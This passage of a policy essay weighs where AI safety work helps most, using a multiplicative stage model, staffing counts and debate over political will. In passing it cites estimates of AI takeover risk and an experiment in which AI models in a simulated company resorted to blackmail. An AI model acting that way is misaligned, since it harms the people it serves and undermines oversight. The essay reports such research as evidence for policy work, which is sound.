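The EU's late rules also show that legislators who hurry have less time to get technical advice. A Council of the EU (2023) paper for the fifth trilogue listed 12 topics on which negotiators hoped to agree. A 36-hour session leaves an average of three hours for each, including foundation models, which they had failed to settle in months. Tired negotiators can still make good decisions, but they have little chance to ask an engineer whether a definition works.

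Shortly after the deal, Haber (2024) complained in an opinion piece for Fortune that the Act dealt with the newest AI in a "comparatively small addendum" and left much of the fine print undefined. Vague rules are usually a bigger problem for small companies than for large ones, which can pay lawyers to plan for several interpretations. Leaving details to the AI Office made the deal possible, but companies then had to wait for the rules to be spelled out.

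Late additions also take on the structure of the law they join, which is a less obvious drawback. The Act is mostly a product-safety law, and it leaves out systems built purely for research and development. This exclusion made sense for the products the Commission had in mind in 2021, but it led to later doubts about whether the Act covers attacks that begin in a company's own tests. Drafters who started with general-purpose models might have noticed the gap, though few people in 2023 were worried about that danger.

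The separate law that some members of Parliament wanted would have given drafters that chance. But if the Commission had proposed it in April 2023 and it had taken 37 months, like the Act, it would have passed in May 2026. By then, the duties that negotiators added in a hurry had already applied for nine months. Adding them was probably the right decision, though the result was untidy. The case for haste is weaker when a mistake is hard to undo. Legislators can correct a bad reporting form the next year, but a ban may have driven a company or research group abroad by the time they change their minds.

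### Company policies and international agreements

The stage model assumes that a government makes policy, so it fits some AI policies badly. A company can notice a problem, write a rule and adopt it in one meeting, without going through legitimation in the usual sense. Managers may need to persuade a board or their staff, but no outside body has to approve a change, as with Anthropic's pledge to pause development. The company also implements the policy and, unless it hires an outsider, evaluates it. The stages are still useful as a checklist of who is missing, such as an independent evaluator.

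International agreements have no world legislature to adopt them and often nobody to enforce them. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink offered an alternative, the norm life cycle. A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour. It emerges when campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt it. If enough follow, a cascade begins, in which other governments join largely to look respectable. Eventually officials internalise the norm and follow it without much debate.

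Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that the tipping point usually comes when about a third of states have adopted a norm, including the states it needs to achieve its purpose. Support for a ban on anti-personnel landmines reached roughly that level in the spring of 1997, and more than 120 countries signed a treaty that December. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still did a lot of good without them, but an agreement on advanced AI without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

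The dialogue those two countries announced in September 2026 is a good test of the two models. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two countries planned to hold their next exchange no later than November.

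In the stage model's terms, the two governments have put advanced AI on a shared agenda and created a channel for discussing it, but haven't formulated a rule that either could adopt. An analyst using the model would wait for a draft text. Finnemore and Sikkink's account suggests looking at behaviour as well, because governments can develop a norm of warning each other before they sign anything. On that view, the norm has barely begun to emerge, since the two sides don't yet use the same name for the subject. Better evidence of the norm would be one government using the channel to report an incident that embarrassed one of its own developers, and the other doing the same after an incident of its own.

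## Where more AI safety work would help most

Even if the stages are only a list of jobs, a policy can fail because nobody does one of those jobs. A law that nobody enforces may do no more good than a bill that never passed. Someone deciding where another researcher, lobbyist or official would help most can start by estimating each stage's chance of success, then multiplying those chances to estimate the policy's overall chance.

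### Six chances multiplied

Suppose a proposal to regulate frontier developers has a 90% chance of getting through research, meaning that somebody shows in time that the danger is real. It then has a 30% chance of reaching the agenda, a 60% chance of becoming a workable draft and a 20% chance of passing. After that, there is a 50% chance that an agency implements it properly and a 70% chance that it survives. Each figure assumes that the earlier stages went well. (Evaluation has no figure of its own because it matters here mainly through its effect on survival.)

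chance of lasting effect = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 1.1%

These chances and costs are invented, although 20% for legitimation isn't far from the 12% of state AI bills that passed in 2025. The table shows the effect of adding 0.1 to one chance and leaving the others unchanged.

| Stage | Chance now | Total after adding 0.1 | Increase in the total | Cost of adding 0.1 | Increase per $1 million |
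|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.9 | 1.26% | 11% | $2 million | 5.6% |
| Agenda-setting | 0.3 | 1.51% | 33% | $5 million | 6.7% |
| Formulation | 0.6 | 1.32% | 17% | $1 million | 16.7% |
| Legitimation | 0.2 | 1.70% | 50% | $20 million | 2.5% |
| Implementation | 0.5 | 1.36% | 20% | $4 million | 5.0% |
| Survival | 0.7 | 1.30% | 14% | $3 million | 4.8% |

Adding 0.1 to legitimation raises the total by half, while adding 0.1 to research raises it by only a ninth. The same addition always does most for the weakest stage, which is why people tend to look for the bottleneck there. But the cost matters as much:

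gain per dollar = (increase in a stage's chance ÷ its current chance) ÷ cost

In this example, legitimation is the weakest stage and the worst place to put the money, because opponents are spending heavily to keep its chance of success low. Formulation is the bottleneck, even though it already succeeds more often than not. Once a good draft exists, a second million dollars would buy much less there, and agenda-setting might become the better choice.

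A law that has already passed has a 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, chance of lasting effect. Raising its chance of successful implementation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases this to 42%. That is a gain of seven percentage points, while adding 0.1 to the new bill's chance of passing gains less than 0.6 of a point. If both improvements took the same resources, the new law would have to be worth about 12 times as much as the old one to be the better choice. This comparison now matters for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

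### When passing a policy does harm

So far the model treats every policy that takes effect as a success. A bad law could shut out careful companies, protect a useless test or use up the one chance to legislate for years. Suppose a well-designed law is worth 100 points and a badly designed one costs 150. If *g* is the chance that the design is good, then:

value of a law that takes effect = 100g − 150(1 − g)

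At *g* = 50%, the value is −25, so a lobbyist who raises the chance of passing such a law by half also raises the expected harm by half. If research or better drafting lifts *g* to 70%, the value becomes +25, and the same lobbying raises the expected benefit instead. Lifting *g* from there to 80% doubles the value to +50, a bigger improvement than adding 0.1 to the chance of passing. Research and formulation therefore matter in two ways, because they affect both whether a policy passes and whether its passing would be good.

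Much of the disagreement over advocacy is about how much harm a bad law would do, which is set at 150 points here. If a bad law would only create some needless paperwork, a loss of 10 points, then passing a law is worthwhile whenever *g* is above about 9%. Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) reasons in roughly this way, because he thinks almost any AI law would be better than letting developers continue as they are. Dean Ball, who worries about early rules that nobody can undo, would put the harm much higher.

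The chances also affect each other, so multiplying them can mislead. A focusing event can raise several at once, as when an accident gets a bill noticed, wins it votes and makes legislators willing to fund the agency. Other changes help at one stage and hurt at another. Suppose a partisan campaign raises the chance of reaching the agenda from 0.3 to 0.4 but also makes the next government keener to repeal the law, which lowers its chance of survival from 0.7 to 0.5. The product then falls slightly, from 1.13% to 1.08%. A sponsor who weakens a bill, as Scott Wiener did between SB 1047 and SB 53, raises its chance of passing but lowers its value.

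### Three or four researchers for every advocate

In 2025, Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He acknowledged that he had an interest in the result, because most of the institutional donors in AI safety had refused to fund his organization, CAIP, and he expected its staff to need other jobs soon.

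His method was rough. He looked at organisations' websites and some LinkedIn profiles, sorted people by job title, split managers and support staff between the two groups, and made quick judgements about who worked on AI governance. He left out government employees, most professors and everyone working on technical alignment. He didn't publish the list, because some organisations prefer not to draw attention to their interest in catastrophic risk, but he offered to show it to people with a good reason.

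Other reasonable ways of counting change the ratio but don't reverse it. Counting all ten people at CAIP, whom he also left out, as advocates would make it 3.1. If every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional, it would be about 2.8. Including the 22 staff of the research group Epoch AI and 64 researchers at three British organisations instead would make it about 5.2. The count is more than a year old, and advocacy has grown since, though much of the new money went on election advertisements, which are a poor substitute for talking to congressional aides.

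Green-Lowe argues that a group should have more people on its central task than on supporting it. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000 builders but nearly useless in a crew of two, where a second builder would get more done. He thinks the central task in AI governance is changing developers' incentives, and he ranks other work by how many steps it is from that task. Legislators and regulators change incentives directly. Advocates are one step away, people who draft laws are two, commentators on other people's proposals are three, and people who write overviews of risks or policy options are four. If each hand-off has an even chance of working, a draft law two steps away has a 25% chance of leading to action, while a general paper four steps away has about a 6% chance.

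He also had evidence that the simplest advocacy, which requires no new papers, was going undone. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover employees of AI developers. The following spring, the director of a representative's district office asked him for material to explain what a data centre is.

The staffing argument is stronger for small changes than for large ones. Moving one researcher into advocacy would increase the number of advocates by 1.8% and reduce the number of researchers by 0.5%. The move is worthwhile if 1% more advocacy does at least 28% as much good as 1% more research, or 55% as much if the researcher is only half as good as the existing advocates. Both thresholds are fairly low. But after 73 such moves the two groups would be equal in size. The next move would then be worthwhile only if 1%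 more advocacy did at least as much good as 1% more research, which can't be determined from headcounts.

The comparison with surveyors also leaves out most of the people who use research. A surveyor's plan is for one building site, but a method for testing whether a model can hack a bank may be useful to the AI Office in Brussels, a standards body and AI developers, even if no American advocate reads it. Green-Lowe's argument is stronger for papers that none of these people can act on. One of his examples is a 73-page RAND report on AI and extinction, which mostly recommended further research.

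His low opinion of commentary is now dated. He wrote that arguing over a compute threshold is useful only if a decent draft exists and competent advocates are already showing it to powerful politicians who listen. Those conditions were rarely met in early 2025. By late 2026, Lori Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act as a member of the incoming majority, so a good two-page criticism of one definition could have changed the text. SB 53's definition of an incident shows how much such a criticism can matter.

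He also prefers several rough proposals to one perfect one. In the model, ten independent proposals with a 1.1% chance each have about an 11% chance that at least one succeeds, while perfecting a single draft only raises its chance to 1.9%. This is persuasive if different people decide whether each one passes. If all ten bills go to the same hostile committee chair, the chance that at least one succeeds is closer to the chance for a single bill than for ten independent ones.

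For people who want to stay in research, Green-Lowe suggests a much smaller commitment than changing careers. After four weeks of work on a paper, they would spend another eight hours trying to get it to someone who can act on it. That adds 5% to the time spent on the paper, and it could help a lot if no official would otherwise have seen it.

### The case that political will is the bottleneck

In mid-2026, the head of the French think tank CeSIA took the argument further in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. By political will he means that powerful people understand the danger and will act on it, and he thinks between 100 and 1,000 of them matter. He tells readers to discount his view because he runs an organisation that tries to persuade these people. He added the words "the current bottleneck" to his planned title because he thinks some research bears directly on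 the problem.

He mainly argues that known precautions go unused. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, could screen each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Experts have recommended this for years and the American government's AI plan mentions it, but he wrote that no country required it. He also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. Shlegeris thinks a list of about 40 measures, none especially hard, would remove much of the danger from misaligned AI.

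He also thinks a small amount of this work can achieve a lot, because so few people do it. He estimates that about five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. Senior colleagues often told him that others were already covering an institution, when somebody had only given one talk there in 2023. Donors then see a second group as duplicating the first. Repeating someone else's work earns little credit in research, but an official is more likely to believe a warning after hearing it from several people who don't work together, so by this argument the second and third briefings may have more effect than the first.

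A reply to the post offers a useful eight-rung ladder for measuring political will. Politicians at the bottom have never heard of the danger. Higher rungs are for those who privately worry about it, those who say so in public, and those who have taken at least one step to reduce it. Politicians at the top keep pushing even when it means giving something up, and they recruit colleagues. Most counts of attention in Congress record what politicians say in public, which is around the middle of the ladder. So political will could still be scarce in the new Congress, even if 30% of its members take catastrophic risk seriously.

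To show how much is at stake, the CeSIA post cites personal estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, of the chance that AI systems take over.

| | Chance of takeover, earlier estimate | Chance of takeover, revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D: about ten people in each company try to add safety measures | 45% | 45% |
| Plan A: a strong international agreement slows development and is enforceable | 7% | 19% |
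| Relative reduction from D to A | 84% | 58% |

Greenblatt replied that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction. He defined the plans somewhat differently in the two estimates, which accounts for part of the change. Both estimates are one researcher's judgement, with no past takeovers to check them against. They also compare a world that follows one plan with a world that follows another, so they don't show what one more advocate would achieve. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of moving from Plan D to Plan A by a tenth of a percentage point. On the revised figures, it would cut the risk of takeover by 0.026 percentage points, a very large achievement for a small group. But the calculation depends on the campaign raising the chance by that much, and nobody knows whether it can.

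The revision also weakens the argument that only political will is missing. Greenblatt thinks a nearly ideal version of Plan A would have about half the risk of the ordinary version, so much of the benefit depends on how well people carry out the plan. The head of CeSIA answers that good implementation mostly follows from deep political will. That is partly true, since a determined government can pay for staff, but the Oakland jobs programme shows that money and goodwill aren't always enough.

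Greenblatt's newer figures accompany *AI 2040*, a long scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader praised the technical detail but thought the political assumptions needed much more work. The scenario seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI much as the safety community does, and it doesn't consider whether a frightened government might take over the companies. CeSIA's head similarly complains that it takes political will as given, when people could try to increase it. The plan depends on politics, and it shows that some of the missing research is about politics.

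### Backlash and lost access

Advocates can make political agreement on AI risk harder. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that alarmists who became prominent in 2023 and 2024, often on social media, demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that AI risk then became too polarised for politicians to agree on. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he would have reason to prefer measured critics to people who want to shut his company down.

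The backlash he describes was real, but its cause is uncertain. The Trump administration had other reasons to favour AI companies, including competition with China and its dislike of regulation. Concern also hadn't divided neatly by party. In mid-2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counted 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. That balance may be harder to keep after the midterm campaign.

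The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that warning people about AI without offering a remedy can push them into racing to build it themselves. He cites OpenAI as a laboratory that grew out of such worries. The head of CeSIA partly agrees, but thinks there are now enough specific requests to make, such as better enforcement of the EU's Code of Practice.

More political will doesn't help much if nobody has worked out how to use it well. The discussion around *Our current big stupid*, a post on preparing for wider agreement about AI risk, suggests that few people are working out which policies a government should adopt if concern rises sharply, because most proposals stay within what politicians will accept today. Good policies were also lacking in 2023, when the best-known response to public alarm was a call for a six-month pause on training the largest models, with no law ready to bring one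 about.

Advocates' messages can also fail because they emphasize harms that don't motivate people to act. A professional advocate who replied to the CeSIA post described a trial by Social Change Lab, with about 3,500 participants, that tested how descriptions of eleven AI harms affected people's willingness to act. People mentioned job loss first, but it was among the weakest at motivating them to act. Extinction resonated least. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did, perhaps because they could picture how it might happen. An advocate relying on instinct would probably have got some of this wrong, so a little research on messages may be among the most useful work in advocacy.

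Losing access is a more personal risk. International bodies invite CeSIA partly because they see it as a serious technical organisation, and its head admits that groups that only campaign can get only so far with these bodies. His answer is for some groups to campaign and others to advise. That can work, but even CeSIA has played down its main concern. It took the page on risks off its website to look more institutional, which its head now considers a mistake. A reader pointed out that a government aide who visited the site after a worrying meeting would find no mention of loss of control, and might conclude that the danger wasn't real. CeSIA's head replied that almost none of its influence comes through the website, which may be right but is hard to know.

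People who have no access to policymakers to protect can do something much simpler. Another reply proposes that people in AI safety spend eight minutes phoning their own representative. If a quarter of the roughly 10,000 members of one online AI safety group are American and all of them called, House offices would hear from about six constituents each on average. The callers would cluster in a few cities, so many offices would hear from nobody, but a call takes so little time that the idea doesn't have to work very well to be worth trying.

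### What research still has to answer

The claim that remedies already exist is much more convincing for today's AI systems than for later ones. The CeSIA post accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. One reader was unsure whether Shlegeris's list of 40 measures was meant to cover systems far beyond human ability. Another, like Ball, worried about models that keep learning after release. Advocates who won a law based on today's tests might then have to start again.

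The head of CeSIA replied that outside evaluations and incident reports would produce the missing evidence, including signs that current methods had stopped working. Casper and colleagues argue much the same. This is a good argument for reporting duties and outside tests, but a weaker one for a law that requires developers to use a particular alignment method.

The model also leaves out a large part of what technical research does. It counts a discovery only if it leads to a policy, but a developer can adopt a better way of monitoring its agents next month without any law. Someone choosing between technical research and advocacy should include that benefit, which Green-Lowe's count of governance researchers doesn't measure. Technical work can also help advocates. In all his presentations to policymakers, the head of CeSIA uses an experiment in which AI models in a simulated company resorted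 to acts such as blackmail. He had thought there were already enough demonstrations of this kind, but changed his mind when he saw how useful this one was.

He expects AI to take over much of the research and leave humans with the slow work of reaching agreement, which would make advocates more valuable. That may happen, but METR's November results suggest that governments still need people to design good tests.

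A critic of early regulation made a more basic objection in the same discussion, arguing that laws about hypothetical dangers usually miss the real ones and annoy both industry and voters, so useful rules will come only after something has gone wrong. He thought governments should until then deal with AI's demands on water and electricity, which voters already understand. The Hugging Face breach makes loss of control look less hypothetical than he suggested. But he may still be right about details, because legislators who write a definition before an accident have to guess what the accident will be like, and California guessed wrong about the first big one.

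### Whether people who can implement a law are scarcer still

Neither Green-Lowe's count nor the argument about political will has much bearing on the people who carry out a law. Green-Lowe thought almost nobody in government was changing developers' behaviour, because in early 2025 there were so few laws to apply, but officials in Brussels and California now have some laws to work with.

An advocate can't replace one of the few officials who understand the models well enough to regulate them. These officials may also have more influence than you'd expect from the headcounts, because companies have a reason to answer their questions. A researcher outside government might write a paper about a missing test and get no reply from the company.

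But implementation also depends on legislation and advocacy. Even a skilled official can only make suggestions if legislators haven't given the agency legal powers. Advocacy protects an agency's budget, so an advocate who spends a month keeping ten technical posts funded is working on implementation.

Training people for these jobs takes longer than lobbying for a bill, so donors who wait until an agency advertises its posts will be too late to train anyone for them. The head of CeSIA founded ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, and says about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, including some at the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. Some of those 150 would have found such work anyway.

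### Choosing a stage at the end of 2026

In Washington, several bills exist and many Democrats agree there is a problem, so another general briefing for a friendly office will do little. A conservative policy expert whom Republican senators trust could do much more, because a bill needs those senators' votes. In the next few months, someone who can precisely define an incident during testing would also be especially useful, since Trahan's text can still be changed.

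California still needs a broader definition of an incident, and the AI Office still needs skilled staff. At the UN and in many national governments, officials have never discussed loss of control with anyone who takes it seriously, so Green-Lowe's advice to have coffee with people still looks right there.

These judgements could be out of date within a few months, so it helps to know which signs would show that they no longer hold. The best role also depends on a person's skills. A good engineer who hates meetings will probably do more in a regulator's testing team than as a lobbyist, even if lobbying would be the better choice for the average person.

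| Stage | Kinds of AI safety work | Skills | Signs that this stage is the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Measuring capabilities, demonstrating failures, testing safeguards, forecasting | Machine learning, statistics, experimental design | Well-informed people disagree about whether the danger is real, or nobody can measure what a rule would depend on |
| Agenda-setting | Briefing officials, talking to journalists, public campaigns, studying which messages work | Clear explanation, patience, knowing who decides | Officials who could act have never had a conversation about the danger, or stop at hacking |
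| Formulation | Drafting bills and amendments, choosing thresholds, defining incidents, testing drafts against past cases | Law, technical knowledge, precise writing | Legislators ask for a text and nobody has one, or a draft misses incidents everyone worries about |
| Legitimation | Lobbying, building coalitions, negotiating amendments, supporting candidates | Political judgement, bargaining, trust in both parties | Good drafts with sponsors keep dying in committee or a few votes short |
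| Implementation | Working at a regulator, writing standards, auditing developers, running a company's compliance team | Engineering, management, inspection, tolerance of bureaucracy | Posts stay empty, reports go unread, or companies don't know what a duty requires |
| Evaluation | Collecting incident and usage data, auditing the regulator, comparing results with and without a safeguard | Statistics, auditing, independence from both sides | Supporters and critics cite the same law as a success and a failure, and no data can settle it |
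| Maintenance or termination | Following budgets and lawsuits, briefing new legislators, preparing replacements for rules that no longer work | Institutional memory, administrative law, contacts in the next government | The original sponsors have left, and nobody responds to a proposed cut or repeal |
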